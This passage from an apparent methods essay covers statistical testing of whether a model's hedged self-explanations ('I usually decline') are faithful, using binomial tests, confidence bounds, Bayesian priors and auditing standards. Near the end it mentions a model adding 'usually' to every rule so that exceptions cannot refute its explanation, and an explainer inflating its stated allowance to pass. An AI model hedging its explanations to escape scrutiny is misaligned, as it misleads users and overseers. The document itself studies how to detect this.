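The simplest approach is to adopt one convention, for example that "usually" always permits 30% exceptions. Everyone then knows the standard in advance, and results for different models are comparable. Several official bodies have done this for probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, while the US intelligence directive ICD 203 defines it as 55% to 80%. In UK intelligence assessments, a "realistic possibility" is a 40% to 50%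 chance. None of these scales defines "usually". Social scientists who use Charles Ragin's fuzzy-set methods similarly compare the share of cases that fit a claim such as "almost always sufficient" with a benchmark set beforehand.

Readers may not share a convention. The European Commission's guideline for medicine leaflets uses "common" for side effects that occur in 1% to 10% of patients, but members of the public take it to mean about 59% on average. In Kucharski's quiz, answers varied most for "realistic possibility". Official scales also differ from one another, as with the two definitions of "likely".

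Publishing the definition separately from the explanation doesn't help much. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested whether 924 members of the public read phrases as ICD 203 defines them. Some participants saw the definitions in brackets beside each phrase, some could open a table or hover over the phrase, and some saw no definitions. Only the brackets improved agreement substantially, from 32% with no definitions to 66%. A convention works better if it starts from how people already read the words, and better still if the explanation itself includes the number, as in "I usually decline (at least 70% of the time)".

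A tester can report a verdict for each of several plausible limits on exceptions, which shows whether the verdict depends on the disputed definition of "usually". If the data refute the loan rule at 20%, 30% and 50%, choosing among those limits doesn't change the verdict. If they refute it at 20% but leave it undecided at 30%, the rule fails only under the stricter limit.

A test that uses a range of allowances may not give a single verdict when a regulator or developer needs one. People may also be tempted to quote whichever verdict they prefer, and trying several allowances after seeing the data raises the risk of a false refutation. The tester can avoid most of these problems by naming one allowance in advance as the main one and publishing the verdicts for all of them.

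Asking the explainer for a number seems the fairest method, because it holds speakers to their own meaning. It also fits the finding that individuals are fairly consistent with themselves. But the answer depends heavily on the wording of the question. A lender asked "What share of these applicants do you approve?" would be estimating the exception rate, and could reasonably say 15%. The same lender could reasonably say 35% when asked for the allowance, as in "How large could that share become before 'usually' was the wrong word?"

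An explainer who knows that a test is coming also has a reason to state a high allowance for exceptions. A lender that answers 49% can approve nearly half of the applicants and still pass, while a more candid lender that answers 10% may fail even though it follows its rule much more often. The tester should therefore publish the stated allowance next to the verdict and refuse any answer of 50% or more, since "usually" means more than half the time.

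A language model's answer may change from run to run, so one answer is not enough. Petridis and colleagues also found that asking models to explain their numbers made each model more consistent but made the numbers differ more between models. A tester who uses this method should settle the wording first, ask the question many times in conversations separate from the test cases, and run the round-trip check. Even then, the model may have made up the number when asked, and the number may have no connection to its choice of "usually" in the original explanation.

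A graded membership function drops the sharp limit altogether. The idea comes from fuzzy set theory, in which something can belong to a category to a degree between 0 and 1. A refusal rate of 80% might count fully as "usually", 50% not at all, and 65% to some extent. A simple version for a refusal rate r, in per cent, would be:

membership = 0 if r is 50 or less; (r − 50) ÷ 25 if r is between 50 and 75; 1 if r is 75 or more

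The limits of 50 and 75 are invented for illustration. The loan model's refusal rate of 65% gives a membership of 15/25, or 0.6. If it had approved six applicants instead of seven, the membership would have been 0.8. A fixed 30% allowance treats six approvals as within the limit and seven as over it, which is a sharp distinction for a word as vague as "usually".

Researchers can estimate such functions from survey answers. The German students gave a lowest, a typical and a highest value for each of 11 frequency words, and the researchers fitted a curve to the answers for each word. "Usually" was not on the list, but the curves for "often", "frequently" and "most of the time" overlapped so heavily that separate allowances for those words would be hard to justify. The curves for "most of the time" and "almost always" were much easier to tell apart.

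One drawback of using membership functions for testing is that the fitted curves fall again at high rates, because people expect to hear "always" about something that happens every time. A model that declined all twenty applicants would then score badly on "usually", although it had made no exceptions. The invented function avoids this by staying at 1.

The more serious drawback is that a membership of 0.6 doesn't settle whether the rule is refuted or supported, and it doesn't mean the rule has a 60% probability of being true. To decide, a tester must choose a cut-off, and any cut-off sets an allowance for exceptions. For example, requiring a membership of at least 0.5 in the function above means requiring a refusal rate of at least 62.5%, which is an allowance of 37.5%. The function is a good way to describe how well a word fits, and it could help a tester choose an allowance, but the tester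 still needs to choose one.

### Allowances of 10, 20, 30 and 50%

For the loan model, a short range of allowances with one main value is the most practical choice. Like a convention, it keeps results comparable, and it doesn't rely on how the model defines "usually". Multiples of 10 are precise enough, given how people round their answers.

| Allowance | Reading | Exceptions in 20 cases at exactly this rate |
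|---|---|---|
| 10% | "Almost always", near the middle of its 6–15% range | 2 |
| 20% | A strict reading of "usually" | 4 |
| 30% | A lenient reading of "usually", and the main allowance | 6 |
| 50% | A bare majority, the literal minimum for "usually" | 10 |

The main allowance for exceptions, 30%, corresponds to the lowest of the seven study averages for "usually". Because this is an average, some speakers would use the word for behaviour with more exceptions. A rule refuted at 30% holds less often than people generally understand "usually" to mean, and an explainer who claims to have meant something weaker can be tested at 50%.

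## How many exceptions are too many?

If "usually" permits exceptions in up to 30% of cases, refuting the rule at the 5% significance level takes at least 10 exceptions in 20 cases. The loan model's seven approvals are too few. They would refute a rule that allowed exceptions in only 10% of cases, and they come fairly close to refuting one that allowed 20%. The result therefore depends mostly on what "usually" means, and much less on which statistical method the tester picks.

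### The exact binomial test

As in the three-case example, the p-value is the chance that a model exactly at its allowance would produce at least as many exceptions as the tester saw. For k exceptions in n cases and an allowance a, it is the upper tail of the binomial distribution:

p-value = sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i)

If a rule allows exceptions in 30% of cases, a model with exactly that exception rate has a 0.164 probability of producing exactly seven exceptions in 20 cases. The probability is 0.114 for eight, 0.065 for nine, 0.031 for ten and 0.017 for eleven or more. These add up to 0.392, so the model would produce seven or more exceptions in about two of every five such tests, and seven is no reason to call the rule false.

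The calculation includes counts of eight and above, which the tester didn't see, because any single count becomes improbable as the number of cases grows. In 1,000 cases, a model with an exception rate of exactly 30% has less than a 3% chance of producing exactly 300 exceptions, even though that is the most likely count. A tester who looked only at the probability of the exact count would therefore refute models that had exactly the allowed number of exceptions.

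The tester calculates the chance of a false refutation at an exception rate of exactly 30%, the highest rate the rule permits, because the chance is greatest there. Suppose ten or more exceptions in 20 cases count as a refutation. A model with a true exception rate of 20% has a 0.3% chance of producing that many, a model at 25% has a 1.4% chance, and a model at 30% has a 4.8% chance. If the tester used 20% for the calculation instead, eight exceptions would be enough for a refutation, and a model at the permitted rate of 30% would fail 23% of the time.

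The critical count is the smallest k with a tail probability of 5% or less. At a 30% allowance, nine exceptions in 20 have a p-value of 0.113 and ten have one of 0.048, so the critical count is ten. The table gives critical counts for three sizes of test. The figure in brackets is the actual risk of a false refutation for a model exactly at its allowance.

| Allowance | 20 cases | 50 cases | 100 cases |
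|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 (4.3%) | 10 (2.5%) | 16 (4.0%) |
| 20% | 8 (3.2%) | 16 (3.1%) | 28 (3.4%) |
| 30% | 10 (4.8%) | 21 (4.8%) | 39 (3.4%) |
| 50% | 15 (2.1%) | 32 (3.2%) | 59 (4.4%) |

The gap between the allowance and the critical share is wide in small tests. With a 30% allowance and 20 cases, a model can approve nine (45%) of the applicants it says it usually declines without refuting its stated rule. With 100 cases, it can approve at most 38%. Testers who find the small-sample figures too lenient need more cases, because lowering the critical count would fail more models that follow their rule.

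The 5% level is also a choice. If a verdict could lead to a fine, a tester might prefer 1%, which raises the critical count for 20 cases and a 30% allowance from 10 to 12. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a much stricter level. It applies the same tail sum to decide whether a language model beats random guessing at finding the right path through a graph without writing out its reasoning. With ten branches to choose from, a guesser is right 10% of the time. The paper requires at least 26 correct answers in 100, because a guesser gets that many less than once in 100,000 tests. At the 5% level, 16 would have been enough.

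Such a strict level suited their problem because the models they had trained on the task mostly scored close to 100% or close to chance. But an explainer that breaks a "usually" rule may exceed its allowance by only 10 or 15 percentage points. At a level of one in 100,000, the loan model would need to approve 16 of 20 applicants before we could conclude that it doesn't usually decline them, and few bad rules would fail.

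### One count, many allowances

The loan model's seven exceptions give a different p-value at each allowance.

| Allowance | Chance of 7 or more exceptions in 20 at exactly this rate | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002 | Refuted |
| 15% | 0.022 | Refuted |
| 20% | 0.087 | Not refuted |
| 25% | 0.214 | Not refuted |
| 30% | 0.392 | Not refuted |
| 50% | 0.942 | Not refuted |

If the model had written "I almost always decline", for which 10% is a reasonable allowance, the tester could call the explanation false with some confidence. The data don't refute "usually" even on the strict reading, which allows 20% exceptions, but an eighth approval would have. Showing that the data support the rule takes a separate test.

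The p-value crosses 5% at an allowance of about 17.7%, known as the Clopper–Pearson lower bound after the statisticians who published the method in 1934. The test refutes every allowance below this bound and none above it, so the bound can replace the table. Eight exceptions would have given a bound of 21.7%, and ten would have given 30.2%, which is just above the main allowance.

A tester could report the loan result like this: "We found 7 exceptions in 20 cases (35%). The long-run exception rate is above 17.7%, at 95% confidence. At the main allowance of 30%, the rule is not refuted (p = 0.39)." Readers can then see that the rule fails if "usually" permits 15% exceptions, but not if it permits 25%.

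Readers can compare the reported bound with any number of permitted exception rates without increasing the risk of a false refutation. The bound can falsely refute a permitted rate only if it is above the model's true exception rate, which happens in at most 5% of tests.

The two-sided 95% interval that most statistical packages report by default is stricter than the one-sided test at 5%, because its lower end leaves only a 2.5% risk on that side. For 7 in 20, this interval runs from 15.4% to 59.2%. The lower end of a two-sided 90% interval matches the one-sided test, as does a one-sided 95% bound if the package offers one.

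### Shortcuts that go wrong in small samples

Many researchers skip the binomial sum and use a normal approximation. They take the observed share and go 1.96 standard errors either way:

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) ÷ n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve more closely as the number of observations grows, and 20 isn't many. If the loan model had approved nobody, the formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, wrongly ruling out the possibility that the model ever approves such an applicant. A model that approves 10% of them would still refuse all 20 about 12% of the time. With one, two or three approvals, the interval extends below 0%.

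Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in intervals they computed for language models on a public 20-question tool-use test. They then measured how often the intervals go wrong when the questions are independent. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They ran this set of 80,000 simulated tests, then repeated it five times.

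A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of tests. With 100 questions, a sample size many people would consider safe, intervals from the normal approximation contained it in only 92.5%, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also contained it in less than 95% of tests.

Two other methods did well. One is the Wilson interval, which also relies on a normal curve but calculates the standard error differently. The ordinary formula takes the standard error from the observed share, which is why it collapses when that share is zero. Wilson's method goes through the possible true rates instead and keeps those from which the observed share is not too many standard errors away, using the standard error that each rate implies. Solving for the lowest such rate gives a one-sided bound:

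lower bound = (k + z²/2 − z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) ÷ (n + z²), with z = 1.645

For seven exceptions in 20 cases, Wilson's method puts the lower bound on the exception rate at 20.2%, while the exact test puts it at 17.7%. The strict reading of "usually" allows exceptions in 20% of cases, so Wilson's method refutes the rule under that reading and the exact test doesn't.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too conservative because its intervals are wider than necessary. They judge a method by how often its intervals contain the true rate, averaged over all the rates a model might have. That standard is sensible for estimating a model's accuracy, but a tester deciding whether to call an explanation false needs to limit the risk of failing a model whose true exception rate is exactly at the allowance. With a 20% allowance, Wilson's method fails a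 model at seven exceptions, and a model with a true rate of 20% produces seven or more in 8.7% of tests, which is above the intended 5%.

The table compares the methods for 20 cases. Each entry gives the critical count and the actual risk of a false refutation at the boundary.

| Method | 10% allowance | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test | 5 (4.3%) | 8 (3.2%) | 10 (4.8%) | 15 (2.1%) |
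| Wilson bound | 5 (4.3%) | 7 (8.7%) | 10 (4.8%) | 14 (5.8%) |
| Normal approximation | 6 (1.1%) | 8 (3.2%) | 10 (4.8%) | 14 (5.8%) |

All three methods give the same answer at the main allowance of 30%, and elsewhere they differ by at most one exception. Raising the allowance from 20% to 30% changes the exact critical count by two. I therefore expect the choice of method to rarely affect the outcome of a dispute over a "usually" rule, although it does in one case, the loan model at 20%. The exact test is the better default for refuting a rule because it is the only one that guarantees the stated limit on false refutations.

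### The probability that the rate is too high

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the model exceeds its allowance, which a p-value does not. It requires a prior, the tester's assumption about how probable each exception rate was before the test. The usual neutral choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k exceptions in n cases, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. For the loan model that is Beta(8, 14), which has an average of 36%.

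The probability that the exception rate exceeds an allowance can be calculated without special software. Under a uniform prior, it equals the probability of seeing k or fewer exceptions in n + 1 cases if the exception rate were exactly the allowance. For the loan model with a 30% allowance, this is the probability of seven or fewer exceptions in 21 cases, or 72%.

This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because almost all of the probability comes from the prior. A uniform prior already gives a 70% probability to exception rates above 30%, since 70% of the range lies there. The twenty applications changed that probability by two percentage points. The next table shows the probability before and after the test for the uniform prior and for Beta(2, 8), which favors lower exception rates and has a mean of 20%.

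| Allowance | Uniform prior: before | After | Trusting prior: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | 77% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 80% | 96% | 44% | 89% |
| 30% | 70% | 72% | 20% | 48% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |

At 10%, the choice of prior hardly matters. At 20%, it decides the verdict if the tester requires a probability of at least 95%, because only the uniform prior gives one that high. At 30%, both the uniform and the trusting prior give probabilities well below 95%. Anyone who publishes such a probability should also publish the prior and, preferably, the "before" figure.

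In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior contained the true rate about as often as they should at every sample size. The main experiment favoured these intervals because it drew the true rates from the uniform distribution used as their prior. The researchers also tried other distributions, including ones where models mostly do well or mostly do badly, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal approximation.

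The Bayesian approach has one real advantage for hedged rules, which is that the allowance can be uncertain as well. Suppose that a tester gives a weight of 25% to the reading of "usually" that permits 20% exceptions, 50% to the reading that permits 30%, and 25% to the literal reading that permits 50%. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the loan model exceeds its allowance is the weighted average:

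0.25 × 0.957 + 0.50 × 0.723 + 0.25 × 0.095 = 0.62

With survey data, the tester could replace the invented weights with readers' answers. A computer would repeatedly draw an exception rate from the Beta distribution and an allowance from the survey, then count how often the rate exceeded the allowance.

The resulting 62% combines uncertainty about the model's exception rate with disagreement about what "usually" means, and a bigger test reduces only the uncertainty. If a tester ran a million applications and found an exception rate of exactly 35%, the probability would settle at 75%, the combined weight of the two readings that allow fewer than 35% exceptions. Someone who sees only the 75% might ask for more testing, which would waste money because more data would not change the figure. It seems better to report the probability for each allowance separately, with the average as an optional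 supplement.

### Caps on deviation in research on human choice

Psychologists who study decisions faced a similar problem long before anyone tested language models. A theory of choice might predict that a person prefers gamble A to gamble B, but people offered the same pair repeatedly don't always make the same choice. The theory has to allow some deviations, or it would fail for almost everyone, but if it allows any number, no set of choices could refute it.

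*QTest* (Regenwetter, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2014) presents a general framework and software for testing theories of this kind. Users must state how far a person's choices may depart from the theory. The software's manual, *QTEST 2.1 Tutorial* (Zwilling, Regenwetter and colleagues, 2017), shows how to set a "supermajority level". At 0.50, a person must choose the predicted gamble at least half the time in the long run, and at 0.75, at least three quarters of the time. In the terms used for the loan model, these are allowances of 50% and 25%.

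*Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?* (Guo, 2018), a doctoral thesis by one of QTest's developers, shows how much the cap matters. Guo tested several theories with caps of 50%, 25% and 10%. In one experiment, 67 adults chose between pairs of gambles. Under one theory, people always prefer the gamble with the larger prize, and under another, the one with the better odds of winning. Under a third, more flexible theory, they compare the gambles on one of these features and turn to the other only if the difference is too small to matter. The table covers 20 of the pairs, each shown to every participant 20 times. It gives the number of participants each theory fitted, meaning that the test did not reject it at the 5% level.

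| Cap on deviations | Larger prize | Better odds | One feature, then the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34 | 29 | 65 |
| 25% | 14 | 9 | 56 |
| 10% | 7 | 6 | 24 |

The rule "this person goes for the larger prize" describes half of the participants with a cap of 50% and about one in ten with a cap of 10%, although the choices are the same in both rows. Guo remarks that the 50% cap may be too lenient, and another result in the thesis supports this. In an earlier experiment with 18 students, the flexible theory fitted all 18 on each of two sets of gambles at that cap, but the same version of the theory fitted both sets for only eight of them.

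QTest's caps apply to each pair of gambles separately, whereas the allowance for the loan rule covers all applicants with a missed payment together. A participant who defies the theory 60% of the time on one pair, and never on the other 19, exceeds a 50% cap although the overall deviation rate is only 3%. Similarly, the loan model might approve 25% of all applicants with a missed payment, which is within a 30% allowance, while approving nearly all of those with high incomes. Whether that breaks the rule depends on whether "usually" applies to applicants as a whole or to every kind of applicant, which is unclear from the wording of most rules. If a tester sets a cap for each group and runs a separate binomial test on each, false rejections accumulate, as Guo warns. QTest instead checks all the caps together.

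The software can instead limit the total deviation. The manual's example has three pairs of gambles and a maximum total of 0.5. A person could then deviate half the time on one pair and never on the others, or about 17% of the time on each of the three. A cap of 25% on each pair would rule out the first pattern and allow the second. Zwilling and colleagues add that the program issues a warning if the maximum distance exceeds 0.5, because the regions that different predictions permit then overlap. The same choices could satisfy two opposite theories. For example, if a "usually" rule allowed 60% exceptions, a lender that approves half of its applicants could say both that it usually declines them and that it usually approves them.

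A lenient cap also makes a theory harder to confirm. The Bayesian version of these tests uses Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose we compare the claim that the loan model's exception rate is at most 50% with a hypothesis that allows any rate, using a uniform prior. Even if the model never made an exception, the Bayes factor could not exceed 2, because the claim rules out only half of the possible rates. The maximum is 3.3 for a 30% cap and 10 for a 10% cap. With the seven exceptions in 20, the Bayes factor is 1.8 for the 50% cap, 0.9 for the 30% cap and 0.006 for the 10% cap.

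Researchers who use QTest often require more than that. *Unraveling the influence of task designs and intrinsic motivation in effort-based decision-making* required a model of a participant's choices to have a Bayes factor above 3.12, the threshold for substantial evidence, and to beat the runner-up by the same ratio. A single rule with a 50% allowance could never exceed 3.12 against an unrestricted rate, however many cases it passed. A rule with a 30% allowance could, but only with two or fewer exceptions in a test of 20 cases.

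## When do the results show that the rule holds?

Seven approvals in twenty neither refute the loan model's rule nor show that it holds. A rule can survive a test just because the test was small. With a 30% allowance and only two applications, no result can refute the rule, because a model exactly at its allowance would approve both applicants 9% of the time. Even a model that approves everyone would survive that test. A test with twenty applications is better but still lenient. A model that approves 45% of the applicants it says it usually declines would make nine or fewer exceptions, and so escape refutation, in 59% of tests.

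To show that a rule holds, the tester has to reverse the burden of proof. The null hypothesis becomes the claim that the exception rate is at or above the allowance, and the tester rejects it only if so few exceptions would be improbable at that rate. The p-value is therefore the lower tail of the binomial distribution, where the test for refutation used the upper one:

p-value for support = sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i)

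If the true exception rate is 30%, the most the rule allows, the probabilities of zero, one and two exceptions in 20 cases are 0.0008, 0.0068 and 0.0278, which add up to 0.035. Adding the probability of three exceptions raises the total to 0.107. So two or fewer exceptions support the rule at the 5% level, but three do not. Counts above two but below the critical count for refutation are inconclusive.

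| Cases | Supported at a 30% allowance | Undecided | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0–2 exceptions | 3–9 | 10 or more |
| 50 | 0–9 | 10–20 | 21 or more |
| 100 | 0–22 | 23–38 | 39 or more |

The loan model's seven exceptions fall well inside the undecided zone. That zone covers observed rates from 15% to 45% in a test of 20 cases, but only 23% to 38% in a test of 100.

The loan model's results don't support the rule even if "usually" allows exceptions in up to 50% of cases. Support would then require five or fewer exceptions in 20, and the model has more, so the tester can't yet say that it declines more than half of these applicants. At a 20% allowance, support would require no exceptions in 20 cases, and at 10%, even that wouldn't be enough.

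The Clopper–Pearson method also gives an upper bound on the exception rate, which is 55.8% for seven exceptions in 20. These results support a rule that allows an exception rate above 55.8% and refute one that allows a rate below the lower bound of 17.7%. They don't settle whether a rule holds if the rate it allows is between the two bounds, so a tester should publish both.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps), already uses three verdicts. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above a threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. In one worked example, the threshold is 85%, equivalent to a 15% allowance, and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 trials. The interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive.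 The same 90% success rate is still inconclusive after 100 trials but passes after 200. Bhardwaj uses two-sided 95% intervals, which are stricter than a one-sided test at 5%, but the exact one-sided test gives the same verdicts at all three sample sizes.

Bhardwaj tests whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one, and passes the new version if the drop in performance isn't significant and the test had enough power to detect a drop of a chosen size. That standard would be too generous for hedged rules. Suppose the loan model approved 38 of 100 applicants, breaking the rule each time. This wouldn't refute a 30% allowance, and the test had a 90% chance of catching a model with a 45% exception rate, so the rule would pass even though the model broke it more often than the allowance permits. The reversed test avoids this because it requires 22 exceptions or fewer.

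### No exceptions at all

If the tester sees no exceptions, the sum has only one term, (1 − a)^n. A model at a 30% exception rate would decline eight applicants in a row 5.8% of the time and nine in a row 4.0% of the time, so nine clean cases support "usually" and eight don't quite. The number needed for any other allowance is the smallest whole number n that satisfies

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − a)

| Allowance | Clean cases needed for support |
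|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Showing that an "almost always" rule holds takes about three times as many cases without a counterexample as showing that a "usually" rule does. No finite number of cases would be enough for an "always" rule, because it allows no counterexamples.

The same equation gives an upper bound, u, on the exception rate after n cases with no exceptions. If the exception rate were u, the probability of seeing no exceptions in n cases would be exactly 5%, so (1 − u)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − u) ≈ −3.0. For small u, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so u is approximately 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, and limited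 it to samples of more than 30.

That limit matters here because tests of "usually" can use fewer cases. After nine clean cases, the rule of three gives a bound of 33%, but the exact figure is 28.3%, so a tester who relied on the rule would ask for an unnecessary tenth case. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that also works at other significance levels. At the 1% level, the 3 becomes 4.6, and "usually" needs 13 clean cases.

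Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the most detailed recent treatment of clean results, meaning tests in which evaluators try to get harmful output from a model and get none. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%. After 2,100 clean prompts, it is 0.14%. To keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model below 5%, an evaluator needs 299 clean prompts if the unacceptable rate is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. All these figures assume that the prompts are independent.

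Kaur also shows that a single failure can be evidence of safety. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. If a model produces only one, that result is nearly seven times as probable at a harm rate of 0.5% as at 1%. The same reasoning applies to hedged rules. One approval in twenty applications is a counterexample to "I always decline" but good evidence for "I usually decline", since a model at the 30% allowance would approve about six.

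### Financial auditors and the tolerable rate

Auditors have used fixed limits on exceptions for decades. For example, if a company requires a manager to approve every payment, an auditor who wants to rely on that control checks a sample for missing approvals. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees audits of public companies, requires the auditor to set a "tolerable rate" of deviations when designing the sample. It suggests 5% or less if the auditor will rely heavily on the control, and 10% or more if other evidence is available.

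The auditor then has to be satisfied that the true deviation rate is not above the tolerable rate. In the standard's example, no deviations in 60 items may be enough for a tolerable rate of 5%, while two or more may not be. The example doesn't cover one deviation, but a binomial calculation shows that one is also too many. A control that fails 5% of the time would show at most one deviation in 60 items 19% of the time, well above the 5% to 10% risk that the standard mentions. An item that the auditor can't check ordinarily counts as a deviation too.

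Auditors are this strict because an auditor who wrongly distrusts a control does some extra work, while one who wrongly trusts it may miss a serious error in the accounts. A lender that advertises its model's explanations as faithful should likewise have to show that the results support them, but a regulator that accuses the lender of giving false explanations should have to show that the results refute them. Auditors can treat "undecided" and "refuted" alike because they don't rely on the control in either case. A faithfulness tester has to separate the two, because calling an undecided rule false accuses the explainer without enough evidence.

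A table from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, reprinted by McGraw Hill, gives upper limits on the deviation rate at a 5% risk. For 20 items, two deviations give a limit of 28.3% and three give 34.4%, so the results support a 30% allowance only up to two deviations. For 50 items, nine deviations give 29.4% and ten give 31.6%, so the cutoff is nine. Both cutoffs match the zones above.

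Some official sample sizes are slightly larger than the exact binomial values. HUD OIG's *Attribute Sampling* (2011), guidance from the inspector general of the US housing department, gives sample sizes for auditors who expect no exceptions. At 90% confidence, it gives 48 items for a tolerable rate of 5% and 23 for a rate of 10%, while the exact values are 45 and 22.

| Confidence | Tolerable rate | HUD sample | Exact binomial | HUD minimum after rounding |
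|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 48 | 45 | 50 |
| 90% | 10% | 23 | 22 | 25 |
| 95% | 5% | 64 | 59 | 65 |
| 95% | 10% | 32 | 29 | 35 |

The reason for the gap is unclear because HUD OIG gives no formula and attributes its figures to sampling software that it doesn't name. The gap can't come from adjusting for a limited number of files, because that adjustment lowers the required sample size. The differences make the test more cautious. With the rounded minimum of 50 items, the test would miss a 5% exception rate 7.7% of the time, compared with the 10% that the guidance accepts.

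The housing guidance also treats exceptions differently from a "usually" rule. Auditors use its tolerable rate to help set the sample size, but they must report every exception they find, and a single one indicates noncompliance. The underlying requirement is therefore closer to "always". Under the loan rule, by contrast, an approval within the allowance isn't a violation.

### Does "usually" mean "not always"?

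If the loan model declined all 200 applicants, an applicant who had read "I usually decline" might feel misled, because "usually" suggests that some people are approved. Having no exceptions may therefore count against the rule, although fewer exceptions have always been better for it so far.

Linguists call this suggestion a scalar implicature. "Usually" and "always" lie on a scale from weaker to stronger, and a listener who hears the weaker word infers that the speaker had a reason not to use the stronger one. The strength of this inference varies greatly between pairs of words. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which everyone took "sometimes" to imply "not always", but only 4% took "ugly" to imply "not hideous".

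Ronai and Xiang (2022), in *Three factors in explaining scalar diversity*, tested "usually". They showed 40 American English speakers short statements containing the weaker word of a pair and asked whether the person making the statement meant to deny the stronger one. Across 60 pairs, the share who said yes ranged from 2.5% to 95%. "Usually" and "always" ranked 45th from the bottom, so the inference from "usually" to "not always" is stronger than most, though weaker than the one from "some" to "not all".

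A speaker can still cancel the implicature. Ronai and Xiang kept only pairs for which a speaker can assert the weaker word and then add the stronger one without sounding odd. "I usually decline these applicants, and in fact I always do" is a little roundabout, but it isn't a contradiction like "I always decline them, but not usually."

Language models may not be reliable judges of this inference. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested small models from two families on 60 word pairs and found that the results varied with the model and the wording of the prompt. The models drew the inference much more often when they chose between two interpretations than when they judged one at a time. The largest model had only 7 billion parameters, so current systems may well do better. Still, a tester should decide whether "usually" has an upper limit before using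 a model to score the tests.

"Not always" is also a poor upper limit for a statistical test, because no finite number of cases that fit the rule can disprove it. A testable limit has to be a number, and 90% conformity (the behaviour fits the rule in 90% of cases) is a reasonable choice. Survey averages for "almost always" are around 90%, so at that level the phrase would describe the behaviour better than "usually".

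### Testing both ends of a band

Suppose the tester decides that "usually" means that a model follows the rule in 60% to 90% of cases, with exceptions in the other 10% to 40%. To show that a model's rate is within this range, the tester can use the two one-sided tests procedure, a standard equivalence test. It is best known from drug regulation, where manufacturers use it to show that the body absorbs a generic medicine about as well as the original.

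The tester must reject two null hypotheses, that the exception rate is 40% or more and that it is 10% or less. Suppose the loan model declines 80 of 100 applicants, making 20 exceptions. If the true rate were 40%, the probability of 20 or fewer exceptions would be below 0.0001. If it were 10%, the probability of 20 or more would be 0.002. Both probabilities are below 0.05, so the tester rejects both hypotheses and concludes that the model's exception rate is between 10% and 40%.

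Running two tests doesn't require a stricter significance level for either one. The exception rate can't be both above 40% and below 10%, so at most one of the null hypotheses is true. The tester would have to reject the true one to wrongly place a model inside the band, and that happens at most 5% of the time.

A tester who prefers the main allowance of 30% exceptions can narrow the band to 70–90% conformity, and a result of 80 conforming cases out of 100 still passes. If the true exception rate were 30%, the probability of seeing 20 or fewer exceptions would be 0.016.

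Small tests can't establish that the exception rate falls within a band such as 10% to 40%. With 20 cases, the tester needs at least five exceptions to show that the rate is above 10%, but no more than three to show that it is below 40%, so no count can show both. With 50 cases, 10 to 13 exceptions would show both, and with 100 cases, 16 to 31 would. The loan model's seven exceptions in 20 cases show that its rate is above 10%, but not that it is below 40%.

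To show that a rule is overcautious, the results must show that conformity is above 90%. This takes at least 29 cases without an exception, because the p-value after 28 is still 5.2%. With one exception, it takes 46 cases. Twenty refusals in a row would therefore support "usually" at a 30% allowance, but they wouldn't show that the model should have said "almost always".

### Is an overcautious rule unfaithful?

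The main argument for calling an understated rule unfaithful is that it misinforms the reader. An applicant who isn't told that the lender practically never approves people with a missed payment may spend time and money on an application. Also, if understatement isn't penalized, a model can add "usually" to every rule it always follows, so that an occasional exception doesn't refute the explanation. This would make its explanations safer for the developer but less useful to everyone else.

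However, the "usually" claim is literally true, since a lender that declines everyone also declines most people. "Usually" may also reflect real uncertainty about whether the model would ever make an exception, because 200 refusals in testing don't show what it would do with an unusual applicant. Penalising the hedge would push models towards "always", which a single exception would refute.

Experiments with people give some support to both sides. *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations* (Sikos, Kim and Grodner, 2019) reports that in earlier studies, between 23% and 83% of adults called true but too-weak sentences false. In the paper's own experiments, American adults marked a fictional boy's biology test, which included sentences such as "Some parrots are birds". When the only choices were "That's right" and "Not quite", the rejection rate for these sentences depended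 partly on how the instructions described the boy. When other participants could also choose "That's wrong", most picked "Not quite", and the description no longer made a detectable difference.

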